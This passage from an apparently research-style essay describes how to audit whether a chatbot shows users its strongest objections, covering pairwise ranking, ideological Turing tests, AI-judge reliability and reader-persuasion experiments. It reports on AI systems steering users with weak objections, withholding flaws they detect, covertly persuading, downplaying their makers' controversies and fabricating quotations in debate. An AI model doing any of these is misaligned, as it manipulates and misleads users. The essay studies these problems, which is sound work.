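The builder next has to merge duplicates, which people can do fairly reliably. Two of the researchers in Kim and colleagues' study judged whether pairs of arguments substantially overlapped, and their agreement was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Finally, an editor should restate every objection at the length the chatbot was allowed, such as two sentences, so that the judges compare the arguments rather than the prose. Objections from models may need the most work. *ArgBench* (2026), which had people rate counterarguments from four fairly small models, found the models slightly better at taking the opposing side than at supporting it with good reasons.

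### Checking the wording with real critics

An *ideological Turing test* can show whether the chatbot or the editor has stated an objection fairly. The test-taker has to present an opposing view well enough to pass for someone who holds it. LessWrong's *ideological turing tests* quotes the original proposal by the economist Bryan Caplan, who offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal.

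Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) turned this idea into a measurement in *The Ideological Turing Test*. They asked 600 people in Britain for three reasons supporting their own view on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit, and three reasons an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated their agreement with these reasons without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much, on average, as with reasons from their own side. Petrova (2026) reports in *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility* that 54% of imitations passed on vaccines, 64% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. People who said they read a lot about the topic or often discussed it with opponents did no better.

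Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a version closer to Caplan's, in which 746 Americans earned a bonus for correctly guessing which political statements were fake.

The same method would work for a chatbot. A builder could mix the chatbot's statement of an objection with statements by philosophers who reject the total view, then ask other philosophers who reject it to rate them all. According to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, Anthropic trains Claude to pass an ideological Turing test. But the bias scores Anthropic published in the same report came from Paired Prompts, which uses an AI grader instead of people who hold the views.

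A chatbot could still pass with a weak man, because raters in this test say only whether they agree with a reason, not whether it is a good one. Auditors should therefore also ask raters, "Is this one of your main reasons for rejecting the view?"

### Ranking the objections in pairs

Judges find it easier to say which of two objections is stronger than to give each one a mark out of ten, and they do it more consistently. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns their choices into scores. It gives each objection *i* a strength s_i and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring *i* to *j* is

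s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Suppose judges compare three objections to the total view, 30 times for each pair, with these invented results:

| Pair | Judges' choices |
|---|---|
| Repugnant Conclusion against a reason to have more children | 20 to 10 |
| Repugnant Conclusion against measuring wellbeing | 24 to 6 |
| A reason to have more children against measuring wellbeing | 20 to 10 |

Strengths of 4 for the Repugnant Conclusion, 2 for the point about children and 1 for measuring wellbeing fit these results exactly. The model then predicts that judges will prefer the Repugnant Conclusion to the measurement objection 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the time, which is 24 times out of 30. Real results usually don't fit exactly, so software finds the strengths that make the judges' choices most probable. A tie commonly counts as one win for each side.

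Judges don't have to compare every pair. If the odds are 2 to 1 that they prefer the Repugnant Conclusion to the point about children, and 2 to 1 that they prefer the point about children to the measurement objection, the model multiplies these to get odds of 4 to 1 that they prefer the Repugnant Conclusion to the measurement objection. This saves a lot of work in large pools. The public dataset Webis-ArgQuality-20 has about 64 arguments on each of its 20 topics. Comparing every pair would take about 2,000 comparisons per topic, but the dataset's rankings used about 700.

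### How far to trust the judges

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open models repeat the comparisons in that dataset. The models compared the arguments in each pair on logic, on rhetoric (how well an argument would persuade its audience) and on how well an argument would help resolve the disagreement. The best model, Llama-70B, agreed with the human judges at a kappa of 0.49. Its ranking of the arguments correlated with the human ranking at 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the measure. Only one person had judged each pair, so some of the disagreement may come from human error. The models gave different verdicts across three runs in fewer than 7.75% of cases, so a builder can't remove most of a model's errors by asking it again.

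Newer models don't necessarily agree with people more. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues, 2026), six models, a teacher and fellow students marked counterarguments written by 35 students. Five of the models scored 0.33 for agreement with the human markers, where 1 is perfect. The researchers see this as general alignment, but models and people could still rank the counterarguments quite differently. The marks also covered style and references, so they didn't measure strength alone.

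*Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models* (Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri, 2025) reports a third result that looks much better, a correlation of 0.82 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human raters, who scored counterarguments on five qualities such as relevance, factual accuracy and persuasiveness. However, the human raters may not have been rewarding strength. They often found general replies more plausible than ones based on facts, and they preferred replies that began by acknowledging the other side. The human raters and all three AI judges ranked the human-written counterarguments last, but the researchers had condensed these from long online posts, partly with an AI model's help, which may have weakened them. The researchers also removed philosophical topics from the test because models tended to answer them blandly, so the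 0.82 is little evidence of how closely AI and human ratings would agree on population ethics.

People find this task hard too. In *Argument Undermining* (2021), three annotators chose between two replies to the same argument. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, their agreement was 0.41 on which reply was more relevant, but only 0.23 on which was the more appropriate counterargument.

Judges also bring their own opinions. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. Another model judged the debates. Across repeated debates on the same question, the judge picked the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. When the debaters took turns, the judge also tended to favour the second speaker. An audit should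 therefore use judges with different views on the question and show each pair of arguments in both orders.

Given these results, a sensible compromise is to have AI judges remove the obviously weak objections and specialists rank the rest. Comparing every pair in a pool of 12 objections takes 66 comparisons, but comparing every pair among the best five takes only 10, which a specialist can do in one sitting.

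### Calculating the strength gap

Only the ratio between two Bradley–Terry strengths matters, since strengths of 40 and 10 predict the same choices as 4 and 1. The gap between the best objection and the one shown should therefore be log₂(s_best / s_shown), the number of times the shown objection's strength would have to double to match the best one's.

| Strength gap | How often judges prefer the best objection |
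|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 89% |

If the best objection has a strength of 4 and the chatbot showed one with a strength of 1, the gap is 2.

Judges should also compare the chatbot's exact words with the editor's version of the same objection, to tell whether the chatbot needs to choose better objections or word them better. Suppose the measurement objection has a strength of 1 in the editor's version but only 0.5 in the chatbot's. The full gap is then 3, of which 2 comes from choosing that objection and 1 from wording it badly.

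A measured gap can be too large because the top-scoring objection has usually won some comparisons by luck, and this problem grows with the size of the pool. Picking the best objection using half the judges and measuring the gap using the other half corrects for this. Small samples also make the gap imprecise. A result of 24 to 6 is compatible with a true preference of anywhere from about 63% to 90%, or a gap of 0.8 to 3.2.

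Even an accurate gap doesn't show how good either objection is. A gap of 0 could mean that the chatbot showed the best of several weak objections. A large gap could come from a small difference that every judge notices, just as nearly everyone would choose $101 over $100. To make the scores easier to interpret, the builder can add a few objections of known quality to the pool, such as an irrelevant remark or an accepted refutation of a different claim, rewritten to fit the format used for this one.

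### Comparing the gaps on both sides

The builder can find out which side a model favours by forcing it to choose, as Pradhan and colleagues did. The builder can then ask the model to defend each side, in separate conversations, and measure the gap for the objection in each answer. The averages below are invented.

| Chatbot | Gap for objections to the side it favours | Gap for objections to the other side | Likely explanation |
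|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | It is bad at finding strong objections |
| B | 2.0 | 0.3 | It is steering users towards its own side |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | It finds strong objections to both |

Chatbot B can find strong objections, because it does so when they count against the side it rejects. Its weak objections to the side it favours could still have an innocent explanation, such as the best objections to that theory being more obscure or harder to explain in two sentences. Testing a second model that favours the opposite side can help rule this out. If both models give weak objections to the same theory, the literature is more likely the cause. If each gives weak objections to the theory it favours, the literature can't explain both results.

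Equal gaps don't fully clear chatbot A either, because a hidden instruction to keep every objection mild would produce the same numbers. Each of its users still sees a weak objection to whatever the answer supports.

One question is not enough, because gaps will vary by topic. If their standard deviation is about 1.5, a builder needs about 35 questions per side for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 1 between the sides.

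How an audit defines "strongest" can reverse its conclusion. In debates run by Carro and colleagues, models won more often when they argued for their own view. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated the ones against that model's view as clearer and more relevant. The models would therefore seem to favor their own side if the audit counted debate wins, but the opposing side if it used ratings of clarity.

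### Flaws a model recognises but does not mention

A chatbot may show a weak objection even though the same model can recognise a better one. Saunders and colleagues looked for this gap by comparing two ways of using a model to choose the better of two answers. In the first, the model scored each answer for flaws. In the second, it wrote a criticism of each answer, and a person checked the criticism and rated its seriousness. If the model could put every flaw it detected into words, both methods should have worked about equally well.

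For summaries, choosing answers by the models' scores gave better results than choosing them by the models' written criticisms. The models apparently detected problems that their criticisms left out, and this difference was no smaller in larger models. It also appeared for a type of logic puzzle, but was reversed for addition and reading comprehension. Another possible explanation for the difference is that a model might give an answer a low score because its style resembles a careless writer's, without having detected any particular mistake.

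Later work suggests that stating a flaw well is a separate skill from detecting it. *RealCritic* (2025) points out that a model can correctly judge a solution wrong and still criticize it poorly, so counting correct verdicts overstates how good a critic is. *DeepCritic* (2025) describes AI criticisms as often brief and superficial, repeating the reasoning they should check. In one example from *Critique-RL* (2025), a partly trained critic spotted an error but gave advice that led to another wrong answer. After a second stage of training, its advice led to the right one. All three studies used problems with checkable answers, but nobody can grade an objection to the total view that way.

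An audit can test for the same problem with objections by asking the model, in separate conversations, to rank the pool, produce the strongest objection, and answer an ordinary question.

| Ranks the best objection first | Produces it on request | Shows it in an ordinary answer | What to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The model doesn't see why the objection is strong, so give it better sources |
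| Yes | No | No | The model can't find the objection alone, so let it choose from a prepared pool |
| Yes | Yes | No | Something about ordinary answers keeps the objection out, so check the instructions and the model's lean |

The last row is the most worrying for a balance safeguard, because lack of ability can't explain it. The middle row is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it may seem, because a model that picks the Repugnant Conclusion from a list has just read it and might never have thought of it otherwise.

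### Style, blind spots and divided experts

Judges may reward length or polish. Builders can't correct for length with a fixed penalty, because its effect varies between models. In the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, ten-sentence arguments changed the models' answers about as often as one-sentence ones on average. But one model changed its answer 10.5 percentage points more often after the longer arguments, and another 3.8 points less often. Keeping all the objections the same length is safer. To test whether judges reward polish over strength, the builder can add a polished version of the crowding objection and a clumsy version of the stronger Repugnant Conclusion to the pool, and see whether the judges pick crowding.

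If the pool of objections lacks the strongest one, the gap between the objection shown and the strongest available will look too small. Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed from the number they catch twice, and the same method works for objections. If one search finds 10 objections, an independent search finds 8, and 4 appear in both, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The two searches found 14 between them, so about 6 are missing. This only works if the searches are independent. Two AI models that produce the same common arguments might find 10 and 8 with all 8 in common, which gives an estimated total of 10, as if nothing were missing. It is better to compare a search by models with one by specialists.

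The hardest problem for an audit in philosophy is that experts disagree about which objections are strong. The Bradley–Terry model gives each objection a single strength, which can completely hide this disagreement. Suppose half of the specialists prefer the Repugnant Conclusion to the point about children 90% of the time, and the other half prefer the point about children 90% of the time. Together they choose each objection equally often, so the model gives both the same strength, although hardly any specialists think the two are equally good.

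Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three equally large groups of specialists rank objections A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of the specialists then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of strengths can reproduce these majorities, and the model again gives all three objections equal strength.

A builder should therefore rank the objections separately for each major school of thought, and check whether the predicted preferences match the actual ones. If the chatbot's objection ranks low in every school, it is weak by any expert standard. If it ranks first in one school and last in another, the audit should report a gap for each school instead of a single one. The chatbot can then tell the user that critics of the total view disagree about the best reason to reject it, and name the main candidates.

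## Testing whether balanced answers move readers

An audit can show that a chatbot chose the weaker of two objections, but it can't show whether the stronger one would have changed anyone's mind. Judges compare objections carefully, while ordinary readers may skim them. Measures of emphasis, such as those of Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, have the same limit because they describe only the answer.

### Slanted models and changed minds

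A model's political lean doesn't necessarily influence its users. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 1,523 Americans discuss policy proposals in three-minute conversations with models whose survey answers leaned clearly left or right on the topic. Models that weren't told to argue had no detectable effect on which side people took (−0.2 percentage points). Telling a model to argue for one side raised its effect by 10.6 points.

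In another study, a model with no assigned position did change opinions. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants, including a control group who only recorded their own views, rated their opinion from 0 to 10 before and after. Compared with the control group, people who spoke to a model with no assigned position moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". When the researchers told the model to maintain a position, though not to persuade, people moved towards that position, by 0.96 points for "not far enough" and 0.38 points for "too far".

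The two studies may disagree because of how they measured opinion. Aldahoul and colleagues recorded only whether people supported or opposed each proposal after the conversation, so they would have missed someone who became slightly less opposed. Their conversations were also much shorter, and in 391 cases the participant never typed a message. The voice study used a finer scale but covered only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. When that model wasn't assigned a position, it wasn't told to present both sides either, so the result doesn't show what a deliberately balanced answer would do.

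An older experiment gives another reason not to judge influence from text alone. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied 935 US voters when Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the expected presidential candidates. Those who discussed the candidates' policies with an AI raised Biden's share of their support from 50.8% to 52.4%, although nobody had told the models to persuade them. Of the three models tested, GPT-4 Turbo favoured Biden least in its replies but had the largest estimated effect, 2.3 points compared with 1.5 for the model that favoured him most. The standard errors were about 0.7, so that order could easily be due to chance. The models are long out of date, and the study is now mainly of historical interest.

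### The reader experiment

To find out whether the choice of objection matters, a builder has to vary the objection and keep everything else the same:

1. Choose a few dozen questions and write one argument for a claim about each. Every reader of that question sees the same argument, word for word.
2. Randomly show readers the argument alone, the argument with the objection the chatbot chose, or the argument with the best objection from the audit. Give both objections the same length and label. A fourth group reads something unrelated, to show how much ratings drift.
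3. Ask readers before and after how likely the claim is to be true, from 0 to 100, and separately how sure they are of their view.
4. Then ask whether the answer tried to persuade them, whether it changed their mind, and whether it left out anything important. These questions come last because they could make readers suspicious.
5. Ask about belief and certainty again several weeks later. Afterwards, show everyone the best objection, so that nobody leaves the study with only a weak one.

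These invented results show what to look for.

| What readers saw | Belief straight after | Belief six weeks later | Certainty straight after | Thought something important was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 50 | 50 | 40 | – |
| Argument alone | 62 | 56 | 48 | 40% |
| Argument and the chatbot's objection | 63 | 57 | 55 | 15% |
| Argument and the best objection | 54 | 52 | 46 | 20% |

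The choice of objection makes a difference of 9 points here. The chatbot's objection lowers belief no more than showing no objection would, but it makes readers surer of their view and less likely to suspect that anything is missing.

Asking readers how persuasive they found an answer can't replace measuring their beliefs. In the voice study, people found the three versions of the model about equally persuasive, although one changed their views more than twice as much as the others. Most people in the writing-assistant experiments likewise denied that the AI had influenced them.

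Rating a claim beforehand may make people reluctant to change their answer. Frantzi and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by asking about feminism alongside two unrelated topics. A builder could do the same, or skip the first rating for a random subset of each group and see whether the results differ.

### Scoring accuracy

Lowering readers' belief in a claim is an improvement only if they believed it too strongly to begin with. On questions with known answers, a builder can check this by making half of the claims false and measuring how often readers judge correctly.

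*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI advocates affect people's judgments of 121 claims about Covid-19. People judged whether a claim was true, then questioned either two AI advocates on opposite sides or a single advocate, who argued for the correct answer about half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two advocates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with one. Of the people who started with the right answer and faced a single advocate arguing for the wrong one, only 49% kept the right answer.

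In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single advocate did not improve it.

Confidence matters as well as accuracy. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probability people give their answer and the result, which counts as 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. In the Covid-19 study, people scored 0.231 after hearing two advocates. After hearing one, they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had said 50% every time.

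Seeing opposing arguments can also lead people to abandon a correct belief. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), when ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was right, adding the other side reduced people's accuracy. When the one-sided explanation was wrong, adding the other side raised accuracy from 35% to 56%. Builders should therefore report results for true and false claims separately. ChatGPT also sometimes gave the same answer in both explanations, so someone has to check that the two actually disagree.

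These experiments show that presenting a second side can help when a separate advocate argues for it. But when an AI system presents both sides as a safeguard, it often writes both the argument and the objection itself. None of the three studies compared a strong objection with a weak one.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The best evidence on everyday use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026). They built a chatbot that people used for ordinary tasks, and after four weeks randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. They secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation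 with an AI that openly argued against their view.

| Change in the direction the AI argued | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Share taking that side on a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Average on a five-step scale | 0.05 steps | 0.49 steps |
| Standardised effect | 0.034 | 0.36 |

The first row measures how many people ended up on each side, not how far they moved on a 0–100 scale. The average changes in the second row would be about 1 point and 12 points on that scale. The 1-point change in the first row was too small to distinguish from zero.

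Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the hidden-argument group never saw it mentioned. But people whose earlier conversations suggested many chances to raise the subject received over twice as many arguments as people whose conversations suggested few, and their opinions moved no further. A brief aside in a conversation about something else may do little to change people's minds.

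The hidden arguments against basic income often acknowledged its benefits first, while those in favour usually argued for it directly. The arguments in favour had the larger estimated effect (0.057 compared with 0.022), but they appeared more often and reached different people, so we can't tell from this experiment whether acknowledging the other side made a difference.

A preliminary study by Velez and colleagues comes closer to testing balance as a safeguard. They paid the platform's users to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half, the chatbot argued that social media is good for mental health and left out the harms, while for the rest it gave both sides equal weight. The one-sided version made people's views 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than the balanced version did. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later. About nine weeks after the researchers removed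 the instructions, it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero.

The change in people's beliefs about what scientists think lasted longer. Eight weeks after the first survey, people who had used the one-sided version were still about 0.1 standard deviations less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. Every chatbot in the test had instructions on the topic, so the test can't show whether the balanced version also changed people's views.

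These experiments varied whether an AI argued for a side, which side it took, or whether it mentioned the other side. None tested how an AI chooses objections. The closest design may be in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), which set out to compare explanations that address a person's likely mistake with explanations that address a random alternative. It studied how well people learn to make decisions, not what they come to believe about a contested claim.

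We therefore can't treat 1 point and 21 points as lower and upper limits for the effect of choosing a weak objection. Someone who asks a chatbot about the total view has already started a conversation about the topic, which Velez and colleagues' users rarely did with basic income. In that respect, the situation is closer to the open conversation than to the hidden asides, but a chatbot may argue much less forcefully in an ordinary answer.

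### How many readers the experiment needs

The smaller the shift a builder wants to detect, the more readers the experiment needs. For two equal groups, the usual formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / shift)²

where n is the number of people in each group. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With a standard deviation of 25 on a 100-point scale, detecting a 10-point shift takes about 98 people per group. A 2-point shift takes about 2,450, because a shift one-fifth the size needs 25 times as many people.

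A small experiment that finds no effect is weak evidence that balanced answers don't move readers. With 98 people per group, it would detect a real 2-point shift only about 9% of the time, and its margin of error would be about ±7 points.

Asking people for their beliefs beforehand can greatly reduce the number of participants needed. If ratings before and after have a correlation of r, the required number falls to roughly 1 − r² times the original. In the voice study's control group, r was 0.94, which would cut 2,450 people per group to about 285. But opinions about feminism are probably much more stable than a newcomer's first impression of population ethics. With an r of 0.6, the experiment would still need about 1,570 people per group.

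Some people will drop out before the follow-up, so the test needs extra recruits. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, 81% of participants answered the final survey. At that rate, a builder who needs 2,450 follow-up answers per group would need to recruit about 3,000 people per group. Adding readers can't make up for testing too few questions, because a result based on one objection to one theory may not apply to any other.

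### Whether small shifts matter

If an AI moved 1% of 10 million users to the other side of a question, that would be 100,000 people, and fewer votes could decide a close election. This is the main argument for taking small effects seriously, but it depends on the AI reaching all those people and on the effect lasting. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Their own weekly surveys also showed no clear sign that the effect of the hidden arguments grew over time.

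Other AI products reach people more easily because users don't have to start a conversation. In an experiment with 2,004 people, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that reading an AI summary in search results moved people's attitudes towards the summary's position. Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes more than those in the middle.

Small shifts also cancel out only if they point in different directions. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models from five families edit human-written posts while preserving their meaning. The families shifted the posts' opinions in largely similar directions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Using several competing models might therefore not remove the bias.

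Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled what happens when people read one another's edited posts. Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a 0–100 scale, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 70, so that a post at 50 reads as 52. If people give 20% of the weight to their original opinion and 80% to the posts they read, the average opinion eventually settles at about 55.7. If they give their original opinion half the weight, it settles at about 51.8. The same 2-point edit can therefore shift the average by about 5.7 points or 1.8, depending on how strongly people hold to their original opinions. These figures come from a model, not from observations of real readers.

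A chatbot's choice of objections could do harm even if the average opinion stayed the same. If it gave everyone a weak objection to what they already believed, people on both sides could become more certain without changing the average. If it chose weak objections at random, it could mislead many people in opposite directions, and their errors could cancel out in the average. The experiment should therefore measure changes in belief and certainty separately for people who started on each side, and measure accuracy wherever the answer is known.

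## Who should choose the objection

Most of the evidence so far concerns how an objection affects readers. A builder also has to decide who chooses the objection. It could be the arguing model, a second model, the user, or a person who holds the opposing view, or it could be left to a random draw. The builder can also show every objection, or stop aiming for balance and have the system state its own verdict. Every one of these designs still involves discretion, but some let an outsider inspect it.

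| Who or what chooses | Main reason for it | How it can still steer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arguing model | It works on any question | It can protect its own answer | Seconds of reading |
| A second model | It has no answer to defend | It may share the first model's lean and gaps | A second model to run |
| The user, by asking for a kind of objection | The user sets the direction | The model still chooses within that kind | The user has to think of what to ask |
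| A believer in the opposing view | Believers know their case and try hard | Somebody picks the believer | Slow to write, quick to read |
| A random draw from an audited pool | The draw ignores the user's views and the model's lean | Somebody decides what enters the pool | Heavy preparation, quick to read |
| Nobody: the reader sees the full ranked list | It hides nothing in the pool | Most readers stop near the top | Minutes of reading |
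| Nobody: the system states its verdict and reasons | The reader can see the lean | The reader may defer to it | Seconds of reading |

The arguing model has the most hidden discretion of any chooser, because it also makes the case and decides whether to answer the objection. Under this design, Pradhan and colleagues found that models criticised users more one-sidedly when the models disagreed with them.

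### When competition brings out the truth

The case for a second model resembles the case for having two lawyers in a courtroom. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined when this works. They assumed that people with a stake in a decision can withhold facts from the person making it, but that the decision maker can verify whatever they disclose. As Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the key condition, at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

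Suppose one advocate gains if a reader accepts the total view and another gains if the reader rejects it. The first will leave out the Repugnant Conclusion, but the second has reason to raise it. If the second raises crowding instead, the first will explain that the total view already accounts for it. The reader needs little knowledge or suspicion, because anything one advocate hides would help the other's case. But a second advocate adds nothing if both want the reader to accept the total view, because neither will mention the Repugnant Conclusion.

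Milgrom and Roberts found that when interests are not so clearly opposed, competition protects only a decision maker who is also suspicious in a sophisticated way. A newcomer to population ethics usually isn't. Two models with similar training may also fail to meet the other conditions:

- They may lean the same way. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models from six companies a survey about human nature, morality and reality. The models agreed on about half of the positions, and the researchers warn against treating them as independent because they share training data and methods.
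- They may not know or think of the same objections that a specialist would. Kim and colleagues' study of newspaper debates found that models return to the same common arguments, so a second model may miss what the first one missed.
- The reader may be unable to verify what they write. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an AI critic that often made up quotations instead of checking the mathematics, and an AI judge that it easily swayed.
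- Space is limited. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosing information is costly, each party may reveal less because it expects others to reveal more. Adding a party can then leave the decision maker worse off.

### Choosing a model from another company

Using a critic from another company is a sensible precaution on some topics. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. But a critic from a different developer may well make the same mistakes as the system it is criticizing.

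Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open models judge the same claims. The researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the judgements, this share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

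The formula for shared errors explains why the benefit is so small. If two models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.36, that rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%, while halving one model's error rate, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.3%. A builder may therefore gain more from a more accurate critic than from one whose mistakes overlap less with the other model's. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes.

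These studies measured wrong answers rather than missing objections, so they offer only indirect evidence about critics. A builder can address a shared lean more directly by assigning the critic a side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, models that could choose their side often abandoned their earlier position for one that suited the judge's described personality. A critic with the same freedom might pick whatever position the user would prefer, so the builder should assign the side and keep the user's views out of the critic's instructions.

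### Experiments with AI debate

Researchers assign sides in experiments on AI debate, and this seems to help people even when the same model argues both sides. In the Covid-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, both debaters were GPT-4o. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates and 60.0% of the time after sessions with a single adviser. The 68 judges completed 448 sessions of each kind.

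Debate helped some judges more than others. The half who held mainstream views about Covid-19 were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debates than after sessions with one adviser. For sceptical judges the gap was 4.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. Each session took about 11 minutes, far longer than most people would spend on a chatbot's closing objection.

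In the newer study by Carro and colleagues, the debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Debate again improved people's accuracy and a single adviser did not, but the debate group started at 41% and the adviser group at 51%, so the debate group had more room to improve. The final scores differ by about 9 points, and with 80 to 90 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points. So the improvement within the debate group is better supported than debate's advantage over the adviser.

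Both studies compared debate with an adviser that was right only about half the time, and a good chatbot should do much better. In Rahman and colleagues' detailed results, judges ended up correct in about 84% of sessions when the single adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to an adviser that was right a share p of the time, their accuracy would be 0.84p + 0.37(1 − p), which exceeds debate's 70.1% once p is above about 0.7. On a subject where a system is right 90% of the time, its plain advice could therefore serve people better overall than a staged debate, although those who ask about the other 10% would be worse off.

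A critic also has to know more than the person judging the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with AI judges on programming and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. Adding the critic improved judgements in three of five pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked far less of the work when there was a critic. A reader who trusts a critic instead of checking its claims could make the same mistake.

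Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference in that study, which suggests one good critique may provide most of the benefit of a debate. But the judge could check a program or a puzzle in a way that nobody can check an objection to the total view.

Replacing the human reader with an AI judge is riskier. In Carro and colleagues' study, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but most of the other models gained little or got worse. A builder shouldn't assume an AI judge can pick the winning objection for the reader.

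### Letting the user ask

A user can ask for "an objection about future generations" or "the best argument from someone who thinks equality matters more". The request is visible, and it rules out unrelated objections. However, users have to know roughly what is missing before they can ask for it, and one who has never heard of the Repugnant Conclusion may ask about crowding instead.

People's existing beliefs also shape their questions. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that narrow search terms combine with narrow results to keep people from changing their minds. Prompting people to correct for this themselves had limited success. Search engines and chatbots that gave broader results did more to get people to update their beliefs. A builder who relies on users to request objections should therefore also show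 one they didn't request.

The user could also tell the system to disagree. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, 59% of people who talked with a chatbot that always opposed them changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those who talked with a balanced one. Each group had fewer than 30 people, and a changed opinion isn't necessarily a better one.

A menu of objection types makes it easier for users to ask for an objection, but whoever writes the menu then steers them. If the menu offers "practical problems" and "problems of measurement" but not "unacceptable implications", few newcomers will find the Repugnant Conclusion.

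### Hearing it from a believer

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic argument for why someone who believes an objection should be the one to make it. In chapter 2, Mill argues that people who know only their own side of a question don't properly know even that, because they can't say why the other side is wrong. They need to hear the opposing arguments from people who believe them, "who defend them in earnest, and do their very utmost for them", and not only from their own teachers, who summarise the arguments and refute them. A chatbot does the same as these teachers when it defends the total view, mentions an objection and answers it.

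The research described earlier on vegetarians' counterarguments and on sincere dissenters offers some support for the part of Mill's argument that concerns knowledge and effort. But advocates don't seem to need to believe what they argue. People often pass ideological Turing tests, and AI debaters with assigned positions have helped human judges. Mill also wrote that where an important truth has no real opponents, people should imagine them and supply the strongest arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could find.

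Many opponents of the total view have published their reasons, so a builder can quote them or pay one to write two sentences. Asking a model to write as an opponent is cheaper but less faithful. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) compared answers GPT-4 wrote as a member of a demographic group with answers from actual members and from outsiders imitating them. GPT-4's answers were often closer to the outsiders'. GPT-4 is an old model and philosophical schools aren't demographic groups, but the result is a reason to have real opponents check any objection a model writes on their behalf.

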